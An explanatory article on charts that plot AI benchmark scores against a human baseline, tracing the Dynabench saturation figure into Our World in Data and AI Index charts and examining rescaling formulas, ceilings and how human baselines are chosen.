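# Charts of AI progress measured against human performance, and their limits

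## What these charts show and where they come from

Many charts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compare AI systems with people. They put the systems' scores on several tests on one scale and show human performance as a single horizontal line. Over the years, the scores rise towards the line and cross it, one after another. Annual reports, news magazines and statistics websites publish such charts. Even to a reader with no technical knowledge, they seem to show that machines used to be worse than people at these tasks and are now better.

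Each of the tests is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The frontier score is the highest score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date, and the human baseline is the score that stands for human performance on it. MMMU, a typical benchmark, consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines that require understanding images as well as text. Its human baseline is 82.6%. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) tracks MMMU in the AI Index, its yearly survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives scores of 59.4% for Google's Gemini at the end of 2023 and 78.2% for OpenAI's o1, the best model of 2024. In about a year, the frontier score rose from 23 points below the human baseline to a little over 4 points below it. Stanford HAI's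 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists MMMU among the benchmarks on which models have reached or come close to the human level.

Each benchmark has its own human baseline. New Atlas' *AI now surpasses humans in almost all performance benchmarks*, a news article about the 2024 AI Index, gives 90% for MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and 85 for a test of common sense about pictures. The chart-maker rescales each benchmark so that all the baselines land at the same height, the human line. The finished chart therefore does not show the original baselines, such as 82.6. Some charts use a gap-closed scale, which puts the human line at 0 and an early model's score, the starting point, at −1 or −100. Others use a percent-of-human scale, which shows each model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so the human line is at 100%.

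The horizontal axis shows years, and each benchmark has a coloured curve, usually labelled with an ability such as "image classification" or "reading comprehension". The older curves rise slowly, while the newer ones start further to the right and rise steeply. The steep curves attract the most attention. New Atlas, for example, told its readers to look at the most recent tests, which appeared as "a close-to-vertical line".

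Each point on a curve is a record score, and successive records may belong to different companies' models. Several curves above the human line also don't show that any single system beat people on everything. For many years, as Stanford HAI recalls in the 2025 edition, researchers split language into separate tasks and built separate models for each. The "AI" that overtook people at classifying images in 2015 could not have taken the reading test. Today one model can often attempt most of the tests on the chart, so "AI" refers to different things in the chart's early and late years.

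### A figure about worn-out tests

Several of the charts in circulation derive from a figure on the first page of *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The figure shows performance on popular benchmarks, scaled so that each benchmark's initial performance is −1 and human performance is 0. Its caption begins "Benchmark saturation over time", and the paper criticizes the benchmarks.

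"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP", a 2021 paper, reported that models had once needed decades to surpass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but needed only a few years on newer ones. Its main example was GLUE, a collection of language tasks released in 2018. GLUE's creators thought solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but models passed the estimate of human performance in about a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and models already ranked above humans on its leaderboard when the paper was published.

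Kiela and colleagues thought practitioners knew that this did not prove machines had learned to understand language. They pointed to how models did on questions that people had written to fool them. In natural language inference, a system reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The best models got more than 90% right on two standard benchmarks for this task, but no more than 50% on the later rounds of a set that people had written to fool models. Models had also beaten the human score on SQuAD 1.1, a reading test in which the system marks the stretch of a passage that answers a question, but they were still far behind humans on questions written to fool them.

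As a remedy, the paper proposed Dynabench, a web platform that replaces the fixed test with one that keeps changing. People try to write examples that a current model gets wrong, other people check that the examples are fair, and the collected examples are used to test and train the next models. The process then repeats with a stronger model. The figure on the paper's first page was meant to show why this effort was needed.

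The sources use the word "saturation" in two ways. Kiela's team later explained it as the point at which the best systems start to surpass human performance. In the AI Index, it means that scores are so high that the test can no longer distinguish between models. The second meaning is more useful. If the human baseline is low, a benchmark may be saturated in the first sense but still have plenty of room to rank models.

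Kiela repeated his complaint to the journal *Science* in 2022, in a feature excerpted in Slashdot's *Computers Ace IQ Tests But Still Make Dumb Mistakes*. He said that benchmarks had made models look "already better than humans", but that everybody in the field knew they were very far from having solved the problem.

### How the figure became a chart of progress

The chart had already reached general readers in December 2022, when Max Roser published *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) on Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics about the world. The essay uses the chart to show how far AI has come, under the heading "The language and image recognition capabilities of AI systems have developed very rapidly". Roser explains that when a curve crosses zero, the human line, the AI system has scored more points in the test than the humans who took it. Next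 to the chart, he warns that performance outside the tests is mixed. In two endnotes, which are lost when someone copies only the chart, he adds that AI models can fail in surprising ways outside the tests and asks readers not to make too much of the apparent speed-up.

Kiela and three co-authors updated the figure in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post for Contextual AI, the company where he then worked. They called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and its datasets "almost prehistoric". Their new plots focused on benchmarks for language models, and they also laid the new curves over the old figure. They described HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a scene, as "basically solved". Among the newer benchmarks, models still lagged noticeably only on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that had resisted earlier models.

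The post opens by repeating the 2021 argument that static benchmarks are to blame for how badly people gauge what AI can do. Oddly, a few lines later the authors report, without objection, that key scientists and publications have used their figure to quickly demonstrate the accelerating progress in AI. Their example is a *Science* article from the year before, quite possibly the one in which Kiela said the benchmarks made the models look better than they were.

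Others then reused the new numbers. The graphics site Voronoi made its own chart from them and concluded that AI had surpassed human performance in quite a few areas and looked set to do so in others. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), published in TIME magazine, included a version under a heading that said roughly that AI was surpassing humans at new tasks at an increasing rate. The article argues that computing power, data and better algorithms drive AI progress in a predictable way, and that all three were likely to keep growing, an argument unrelated to worn-out tests.

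Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) is now the version that anyone can look up and reuse. It has 12 curves covering 1998 to 2023, with human performance set at 0 and each curve starting at −100. Our World in Data last updated it in April 2024. In late 2026 it was still online, but its data ended in 2023, so it included no models from the past two and a half years. The next update was due in January 2027.

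In this chart, Our World in Data also replaced each benchmark's name with the ability it judged the benchmark mainly to test. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became "Handwriting recognition", and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, became "Math problem-solving". HellaSwag became "Predictive reasoning" and BIG-Bench Hard became "Complex reasoning". The change is understandable, since hardly anyone outside the field knows what HellaSwag is, and the page explains every substitution. But readers who see "Handwriting recognition" are less likely to ask what the test is than readers who see "MNIST".

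### The AI Index chart

Stanford HAI updates its chart yearly and plots AI scores as a percentage of human performance. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) plotted nine benchmarks, each chosen by the AI Index team to represent one task. On this chart, AI crossed the human baseline for classifying images in 2015 and for basic reading comprehension two years later. Visual reasoning followed in 2020, and natural language inference the year after. Scores in competition mathematics and common sense about pictures were still below the baseline.

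The selection of benchmarks changes from edition to edition. In 2025 the team dropped three and added two harder ones, MMMU and GPQA Diamond (a set of doctoral-level science questions). In 2026 it added AIME (a mathematics competition), a software engineering benchmark, and a benchmark for operating a computer, bringing the total to 11.

The 2024 edition received unusually wide coverage, which worded its claim in different ways. HAI's own summary was "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all." The World Economic Forum (2024) reprinted the chart under the words "AI is outperforming humans on various tasks". New Atlas extended the claim to "almost all performance benchmarks". The journal *Nature* put the chart in an article headlined "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", which omits both "some" and "benchmarks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used that headline as the title of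 her reply, adding "Really?" She argued that a benchmark may be named after a general ability, but beating people on the benchmark is not the same as beating them at the ability.

| Chart | What it plots | Human line | Last data year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiela and colleagues, 2021 | Popular benchmarks of the time | 0, with the starting point at −1 | 2021 at the latest |
| Contextual AI, 2023 | Language-model benchmarks, also laid over the 2021 figure | 0, with the starting point at −1 | 2023 |
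| Our World in Data, 2024 | 12 benchmarks under the names of abilities | 0, with the starting point at −100 | 2023 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | 9 benchmarks | 100% | 2023 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 8 benchmarks | 100% | 2024 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 11 benchmarks | 100% | 2025 |

A chart made to discredit benchmarks came to be used as evidence of what AI can do, and I suspect no one had to distort anything for that to happen.

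A curve that rises steeply to the human line may mean that the models became much better or that the test was easier than its makers believed, and it looks the same in either case. Kiela and colleagues held that both were true, calling the results "remarkable achievements" and the tests "artificially easy". Readers choose between these explanations mostly based on the text around the chart. The same curves can seem to be about the tests under a caption about benchmark saturation, and about the models under a heading about AI capabilities. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI combines both readings in one sentence, saying that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it "and surpassing human-level performance".

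### From the score to the ability

People routinely draw conclusions about each other from test scores, often with good reason. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. We can reasonably expect a student who does well on it to be a competent lawyer, because the examiners designed it to test whether a human has the knowledge and reasoning that legal practice demands. Readers draw the same kind of conclusion when they see a model above the human line on a chart.

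Take the curve for basic reading comprehension, which stands for SQuAD 1.1 and crossed the human line in 2017. The natural conclusion is that AI now reads better than people do. To get there from the chart, one needs four premises:

1. **The model's score exceeds the baseline.** The model did better on the SQuAD questions than the human score on record, and the two scores are comparable.
2. **The baseline represents people.** The number behind the human line stands for human readers, or at least for some group of them that the claim has in mind. A commenter under the New Atlas article put the issue in two words: "Which human?"
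3. **The test represents the ability.** Marking the stretch of a passage that answers a question is a fair sample of what people mean by reading comprehension. Researchers speak here of validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability in question.
4. **The ability carries over to real tasks.** A system that reads well in the test will also read well when somebody gives it a contract or a patient's file.

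The chart displays only the first of these. The reader infers the other two, partly from the label on the curve. Kiela and colleagues expressed doubts about all three on the page where their figure first appeared. They wrote of "the narrow criteria used to define human performance", said that benchmark tasks were not adequate proxies for the capabilities researchers sought, and observed that models with superhuman scores still "falter in real-world scenarios".

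## The formulas that put different tests on one scale

All sensible formulas give the same answer about whether a model scored above the human baseline, because that depends only on the two scores. How far above it appears depends on the chart-maker's choice of unit, which can place the same result just over the human line or far above it.

The conversions use four numbers. X is the model's score, H is the human baseline and S is the starting point. R is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% when every question has four options and nearly zero when the model has to write its own answer.

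GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, is a convenient example because all four numbers are available. Each of its 198 questions has four options, so R is 25. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, which can serve as S. Stanford HAI reports that expert human validators scored 81.2%, which is H, and that the best result of 2025 was 93%, which is X. Those experts may not represent people in general.

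### Scales with two fixed points

Contextual AI's 2023 post states the gap-closed formula in one line:

gap-closed score = (X − H) / |S − H|

The formula first subtracts H from every score, which puts the human baseline at 0 and the starting point at 39 − 81.2 = −42.2. It then divides everything by 42.2, the absolute value of that number (its size without the sign, written with vertical bars), which moves the starting point to −1. One unit on this scale is therefore the gap between the first model's score and the human baseline. The 93% result is 11.8 points above the baseline, and 11.8 / 42.2 gives +0.28. On the Our World in Data version, which starts at −100, it would be +28.

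Stanford HAI simply divides the model's score by the human baseline:

percent-of-human score = 100 × X / H

The 93% result becomes 115%. Most people can read this scale without help, which is an advantage in an annual report for policymakers and journalists. But zero on the scale means a test score of zero, and hardly anyone who completes a long multiple-choice test gets every question wrong. A program that picked answers at random on GPQA Diamond would get about a quarter of them right, and the chart would show it at 31% of human performance.

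The chance-corrected scale removes the contribution of guessing:

chance-corrected score = (X − R) / (H − R)

We can derive this formula by supposing that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. With scores written as fractions, its score is X = k + (1 − k)R, so k = (X − R) / (1 − R). For the 93% result, k is 0.68 / 0.75, or about 91%. For the experts' 81.2%, k is about 75%. When we divide the model's k by the experts' k, the term 1 − R cancels, leaving the formula above and a result of 121%. Researchers who test AI on Atari video games use the same formula, with a random player's score as R.

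This picture of guessing is crude, because someone who can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and a tempting wrong answer can pull a half-informed model below 25%. The correction is also small for a strong model. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, so R drops from 25 to 10. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 85% with four options and 82% with ten. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy typically drops by 16% to 33% between the two benchmarks. For strong models, the loss of lucky guesses explains only a few points of that drop, so most of it must come from harder questions.

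These scales are more closely related than they look. Each one fixes the human baseline and some lower score A, and draws a straight line through the two:

(X − A) / (H − A)

With A = 0 this is the percent-of-human scale, and with A = R it is the chance-corrected scale. With A = S it is the gap-closed scale plus 1, because the gap-closed scale puts the human line at 0 instead of 1. In these units the GPQA Diamond result is 115%, 121% or 128%, depending on whether the bottom of the scale is a score of 0, 25 or 39. Raising the bottom shortens the distance to the human line, so any step beyond that line looks bigger.

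### Scales that take account of the maximum

None of the formulas so far includes the highest possible score. A model at 93% can gain only 7 more points, and two other scales account for this limit.

The ratio of error rates divides the model's share of wrong answers by the human share:

error ratio = (100 − X) / (100 − H)

On GPQA Diamond, the ratio of the model's error rate to the experts' is 7 / 18.8, or 0.37. The test has 198 questions, of which the model gets about 14 wrong and the experts would get about 37 wrong. A ratio of 1 matches human performance, lower is better, and 0 is a perfect score. The ratio needs no starting point, and correcting for guessing doesn't change it because the correction multiplies both error rates by the same factor.

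Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The model's odds are 93 to 7, or about 13.3 to 1, and the experts' are 81.2 to 18.8, or about 4.3 to 1. The log-odds are 2.59 for the model and 1.46 for the experts. The difference of 1.12 means that the model's odds are about three times the experts'. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor. A score of 50% is at 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, 95% at 3 and 98% at 4, so the rise from 95% to 98% takes up as much room as the rise from 50% to 73%.

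The table applies all five conversions to six GPQA Diamond scores. One is the 87.7% that OpenAI's o3 scored in late 2024, when it became the first model to pass the expert baseline.

| Plain score | Gap-closed | Percent-of-human | Chance-corrected | Error ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | −1.33 | 31% | 0% | 3.99 | −1.10 |
| 39% (GPT-4) | −1 | 48% | 25% | 3.24 | −0.45 |
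| 81.2% (human experts) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.46 |
| 87.7% (o3, late 2024) | +0.15 | 108% | 112% | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| 93% (best of 2025) | +0.28 | 115% | 121% | 0.37 | 2.59 |
| 100% (perfect) | +0.45 | 123% | 133% | 0 | no finite value |

All five columns rank the scores in the same order, so switching between these formulas doesn't change how models rank on a single benchmark. It does change the apparent size of the steps, which is usually what people look for in a trend chart.

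### The room above the human line

As the bottom row of the table shows, a perfect score on GPQA Diamond is +0.45 on the gap-closed scale, so no model can go higher. This ceiling is (100 − H) / (H − S), where H is the human baseline and S is the starting score. If the human baseline were 100, the ceiling would be 0, and a model could match the baseline but never exceed it. If the baseline were 60, with the same starting score, the ceiling would be +1.9. A curve that rises past the human line and then goes flat may therefore have reached the end of the test, so we can't tell from the flat stretch whether the models have stopped improving.

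The percent-of-human scale has the same property, with a ceiling of 100 / H. The human baseline for MATH is 90%, so a model that solved every problem would appear at 111%, while the model that got 7% of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong appears at 115%. A reader comparing the two curves would conclude that AI has a bigger lead over people in science than in mathematics, even though no model could score higher on MATH.

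The tests on which people do worst therefore leave the most room for AI to look superhuman. Stanford HAI reports that human experts got 53.7% right under a 15-minute time limit on LongBench v2, a test of expert-level questions about very long documents, so a perfect model would score 186% of human performance. On a test that human experts had almost mastered, a perfect model would score only slightly above 100%.

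The error ratio avoids this problem because a perfect score is 0 whatever the baseline, though the ratio is undefined when people make no errors. Log-odds have no ceiling, but they are unstable near a perfect score. On a 198-question test, going from 196 to 197 right answers moves a model about 35 times as far up the log-odds scale as going from 99 to 100, so one lucky guess can look like a breakthrough. A model that answers everything correctly can't be placed on the scale at all.

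### Large improvements that look small

Between o3 and the best result of 2025, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 5.3 points. On the percent-of-human scale this is a modest rise, from 108% to 115%, but the error rate fell by 43%, from 12.3% to 7%. If GPT-4 had gained 5.3 points from its 39%, all three straight-line scales would have shown a rise of the same size, although its errors would have fallen by only 9%.

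Comparisons with humans have the same problem. The best model on LongBench v2 scored 57.7%, which is 107% of the experts' score. On GPQA Diamond, o3's score was 108% of the experts' score. The two results would look almost the same on a percent-of-human chart, but o3 made about a third fewer errors than the experts it was compared with, while the LongBench v2 model made only about 9% fewer.

On Stanford HAI's scale, 105% means, for example, that a model performs 5% better than the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, that is a raw score of about 85.3%, or 22% fewer errors than the experts made. On a test where people score 98%, a model that makes no errors reaches only 102%.

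When a model scores below the human level, the percent-of-human scale can make it look better than it is. ClockBench tests whether models can read analog clocks. According to Stanford HAI, people read correctly formatted clocks accurately 90.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 High, the top model in March 2026, managed 50.6%. That is 56% of human performance, but the model made about five times as many errors as people did.

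The shape of a whole curve can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a model family's error rate halves every year, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The plain score rises by 20 points, then 10, 5 and 2.5, so progress appears to be slowing on any of the straight-line scales. On the log-odds scale, the yearly steps are 0.98, 0.81, 0.75 and 0.72, which looks like nearly steady progress. Honest charts of these numbers can therefore support both the claim that AI progress is slowing and the claim that it isn't.

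Comparisons between models also depend on the unit. Stanford HAI describes the top of the MMLU-Pro ranking as tightly clustered, with just over 4 percentage points between the leading model (91.2%) and the fifteenth (87%). But the leading model makes about a third fewer errors than the fifteenth.

The error ratio suits some purposes better than others. Suppose a company has a system answer 1,000 questions and its accuracy rises from 87.7% to 93%. The company gets 930 right answers instead of 877, which is 6% more. If an employee has to find and repair every wrong answer, the repairs drop from 123 to 70, which is 43% fewer. The percent-of-human scale better reflects the benefit when the company values right answers and wrong ones do little harm, while the error ratio is the better guide when mistakes are expensive. However, the error ratio is less reliable near the top of the scale, where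 so few errors remain that a few faults in the answer key can account for a large share of them.

### Tests that count mistakes

On some benchmarks, unlike those discussed so far, a lower score is better. Switchboard, for example, tests speech recognition on recorded telephone conversations, and researchers report the share of words that a system gets wrong.

If such numbers go into the gap-closed formula unchanged, the curve comes out upside down. In an invented example, an early system gets 20% of the words wrong, people get 5% wrong, and a later system gets 4% wrong. The early system scores (20 − 5) / |20 − 5| = +1, far above the human line. The later system, which is better than people, scores (4 − 5) / 15 = −0.07, just below the line. The chart would show performance falling from superhuman to slightly below human.

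The usual remedy is to convert errors into accuracy first. The figures become 80, 95 and 96, and the two systems correctly score −1 and +0.07. Another remedy is to drop the absolute value and divide by H − S, so that the denominator changes sign together with the numerator. But an early model that already beats people would then also score −1, as if it were far behind them, whereas the formula with the absolute value would correctly give it +1.

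Switchboard's curve rises like all the others in the 2021 Dynabench figure, so the researchers evidently dealt with the problem somehow. But the formula appears in Contextual AI's post without any mention of a conversion, and anyone who rebuilds the chart from that formula alone will get the speech curve wrong.

The percent-of-human scale also requires converting error rates to accuracy. With raw error rates, the better-than-human system in the example, whose error rate is 4% against 5% for people, would appear at 4 / 5 = 80% of human performance. After conversion, it appears at 96 / 95, or 101%. It is correct to describe this system either as 1% better than people or as making 20% fewer mistakes.

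### "Close to 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

The 2026 AI Index contains an example of how easily readers can lose track of the unit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Human reviewers have checked the problems. For each one, a model gets the program's code and a description of what is wrong, and must produce a working fix.

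Stanford HAI's chart of AI against human performance shows percentages of the human baseline. In the accompanying text, Stanford HAI writes that performance on this benchmark rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". It writes in the sentence just before that models are still below the human baseline in software engineering, so "close to 100%" seems to mean close to that baseline, not that the best models solve nearly every problem.

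The plain scores are in the coding section of the same chapter, about 25 pages later. As of February 2026, the leading model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved about 76.8% of the problems, and several others, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, solved between 70% and 76%. All of them ran in the same harness, the software around a model during a test, so the differences in their scores reflect the models. The chapter's timeline of model releases gives similar figures for 2025, with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and about 76.3% for GPT-5.1 in November. By these figures, models that had nearly reached 100% on the chart still failed on almost a quarter of the problems.

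A reader needs H to convert one figure to the other, but the report does not give it. The charts for GPQA Diamond and MMMU have a labelled human line, but the SWE-bench chart has none. The appendix of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the model scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and company publications, and that the team assumes company figures are accurate. It lists no human baseline for SWE-bench Verified or any other benchmark. Stanford HAI also links to an online folder with the raw data behind its charts, where a reader could look for H.

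We can roughly guess H, the missing human baseline. If the chart used a 2025 score of about 77%, and if "close to 100%" means at least 95% of the baseline but still below it, then H lies between about 77 and 81. With H at 80, the 2024 figure of 60% would be a plain score of about 48%, and the year's gain would be about 29 points instead of the 40 implied by the headline. This is only a reconstruction, because the chart may have used scores reported by companies, which are often higher than those on independent leaderboards. A human baseline of 100% would make the percentage of the baseline equal to the plain score, so we can rule it out unless the chart and the coding section rest on very different scores.

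The report's list of main findings gives the unit, in the clumsy phrase "near 100% of meeting the human baseline", but other accounts leave it out. The report's web page, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), says "from 60% to near 100% in a single year", with no mention of a baseline. The Decoder's news article *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) likewise has performance jumping from 60 to nearly 100 percent. The heading of Vaughan's blog post for software teams, *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (2026), drops the "nearly" too and puts "SWE-bench at 100%". His readers run coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with some independence. A team that believes its agent solves practically every problem may well check the agent's work less carefully than one that expects it to fail on one problem in four.

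A second mistake is to compare percentages of the human baseline with percentages of tasks, because Stanford HAI's list of main findings uses both for benchmarks from the same chart. It gives "near 100%" of the human baseline for SWE-bench Verified, but for OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer, it says that task success rose from 12% to about 66%. Comparing these figures directly produces a gap of more than 30 points and makes models look far better at repairing software than at using a computer. In plain scores, the comparison is roughly 77% against 66%. As percentages of the human baseline, it is close to 100% against at least 92%, since Stanford HAI puts the best OSWorld result within 6 points of human performance.

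Part of the trouble is that a percent sign can mark either a plain score or a share of the human baseline. The gap-closed scale is awkward but much harder to misread this way. The SWE-bench result would have been slightly below 0 on that scale, and no journalist would have reported that as a test score.

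## Whose performance counts as human performance

All the formulas for rescaling a score use a human baseline, which usually comes from the people who made the benchmark and depends heavily on whom they tested. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has gathered published baselines for 17 benchmarks, lists human scores of 40% for a computer science PhD student and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reports a score of 60.3% for the company's older model GPT-4o. That is 151% of human performance if the student is the baseline, and 67% if the medallist is.

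### Five kinds of human baseline

Published baselines fall into roughly five kinds. The examples in the table come from the Lab's collection.

| Kind of baseline | Benchmark | Who it was | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average untrained person | MMLU | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| Skilled non-specialist | MATH | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| Expert | MMLU | Experts, as the benchmark's creators estimated | 89.8% |
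| Pooled group | HellaSwag | Majority vote of five crowd workers | 95.6% |
| Best individual | MATH | One olympiad medallist | 90% |

Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay, often through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. They scored 34.5% on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, that score means they knew about 13% of the answers. MMLU covers many specialist subjects, so the low score mostly shows that people do badly on exams in subjects they never studied.

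The 89.8% for experts is an estimate, not a measured score. *Superhuman?*, a One Useful Thing newsletter essay about such comparisons, gives it as 90% for experts "in their fields". Read that way, it describes a team in which the lawyer answers the law questions and the doctor answers the medical ones, and probably no single person could match it. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU, which is 98% of the estimate for experts and 255% of the crowd workers' score.

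Skilled non-specialists are educated people working outside their own field. The Lab puts the human testers of OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, in this group because they were computer science students who didn't know the software in the test. They scored 72.4%.

Comparisons with the best individual are common in games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and its quiz program Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two *Jeopardy!* champions. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, contrast these matches with their own field, natural language understanding (NLU), where they think researchers often estimate the human baseline naively or vaguely. In language tests, "superhuman" has often meant better than crowd workers, whereas in chess it means better than the champion.

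A chart with one human line plots all these people's scores at the same height. On the AI Index chart, the baseline for MATH matches the medallist's score, and the one for GPQA Diamond comes from experts in the subject. The OSWorld baseline appears to come from the students, since Stanford HAI puts the best model, at about 66%, within 6 points of it. A model just below the line has therefore nearly matched an olympiad champion if the test is mathematics, but students who were new to the programs if the test is computer use.

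### Averaging people and pooling them

Researchers who test several people can average their scores or combine their answers, and combining usually gives a much higher baseline. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The Lab lists 77% for the average crowd worker and 98% for a panel, which gets credit when at least two participants solved part of a task within two attempts. On its successor, ARC-AGI-2, the average participant solved 60% of the tasks, but each task was solved by at least two people. A model that solved 80% of ARC-AGI-2 would be well above the average participant and well below the combined result.

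HellaSwag's 95.6% comes from majority votes, and a little arithmetic shows how much voting can add. Suppose five people each have an 80% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

If the human line on a chart shows the majority vote of five people who each score 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the line would be at 94%. In practice the gain is usually smaller because people tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share.

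Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports two human baselines for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Around forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI, and the best team won $1,000. The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini, the best AI system on the benchmark at the time, solved 22%. But if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, the human score is 35%.

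The model solved 5 problems, the average team solved between 4 and 5, and all the teams together solved 8. The model was therefore at about 115% of human performance when compared with the average team, and about 63% when compared with all the teams together. If the teams' successes had been independent, eight teams that each solved 19% of the problems would together have solved about 81%. They solved less than half that many, so they must have mostly solved the same ones.

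Epoch AI thinks the average is too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields, and that the pooled figure is too high because the teams had eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. The competition also had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the two human figures rose to about 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, although its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. Epoch AI therefore doubts the adjustment and puts the human baseline somewhere between 30% and 50%, a 20-point range even though the test was purpose-built and the participants were able and motivated.

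AI companies pool answers too. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts and chose among them. OpenAI used the 93% score to place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, although students submit only one answer per problem.

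### How the SuperGLUE and SQuAD baselines came about

SuperGLUE and SQuAD supplied much of the early evidence that machines had overtaken people at language. When Declerck and colleagues examined the two benchmarks, humans ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six of its ten tasks, two of which are diagnostic sets. The researchers checked the original papers to find out who these humans were. The table shows five of the tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems. A dash marks details the researchers don't give.

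| SuperGLUE task | Share of test items people answered | Method of combining answers | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 3% | Majority of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 17% | Majority of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two contexts?) | 21% | Average | – | 80.0 | 77.7 |
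| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 100% | Majority of four | Undeclared | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (fill in a missing name in a news story) | 100% | – | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

Declerck and colleagues consider the second column the most glaring problem. On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions, while the systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions. A small random sample favors neither side, but it gives an imprecise score. People got 89 right, so the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, which includes the best system's 92.4%. The result therefore doesn't show whether people or machines are better at BoolQ.

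The mixture of votes and averages matters more, because it moves the human line in a known direction. WiC is one of the few tasks where people stayed ahead, and they did so without voting. By the arithmetic above, five independent voters who are each right 80% of the time would reach 94% by majority vote. But people's errors on WiC are probably not independent. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged six WiC items. For one item, they had to decide whether "line" means the same in a sentence about a dead telephone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line". Eleven said yes, in agreement with the answer key, and fourteen said no, so a majority vote would have been marked wrong.

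SQuAD 1.1 used neither method. At least three people answered each question by marking a stretch of the passage, and the researchers scored one person's answer as the human attempt, using the others' as the correct answers. Under the strictest scoring, "in 1925" counts as wrong if the others marked "1925". The instructions also advised workers to do five questions in two minutes. The "basic reading comprehension" curve relies on this procedure, which Declerck and colleagues think probably underestimates people. The best systems eventually beat the human score by 8.3 points on exact matches. On SQuAD 2.0, which took a majority vote of about five answers per question, they beat it by 4.1. SQuAD 2.0 also includes questions with no answer, so the voting may explain only part of the difference.

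Where researchers declared pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to poor work, particularly on ReCoRD. This is plausible but still a guess, because the comparison is between different tasks rather than different wages for the same task.

The evidence for faulty answer keys is better. One MultiRC item asks what affects the motion of a moving object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader loses points on such items. Four native speakers took the entire MultiRC test and voted on the answers, yet they still got 18.2% wrong. Contradictory keys seem a likelier cause than carelessness.

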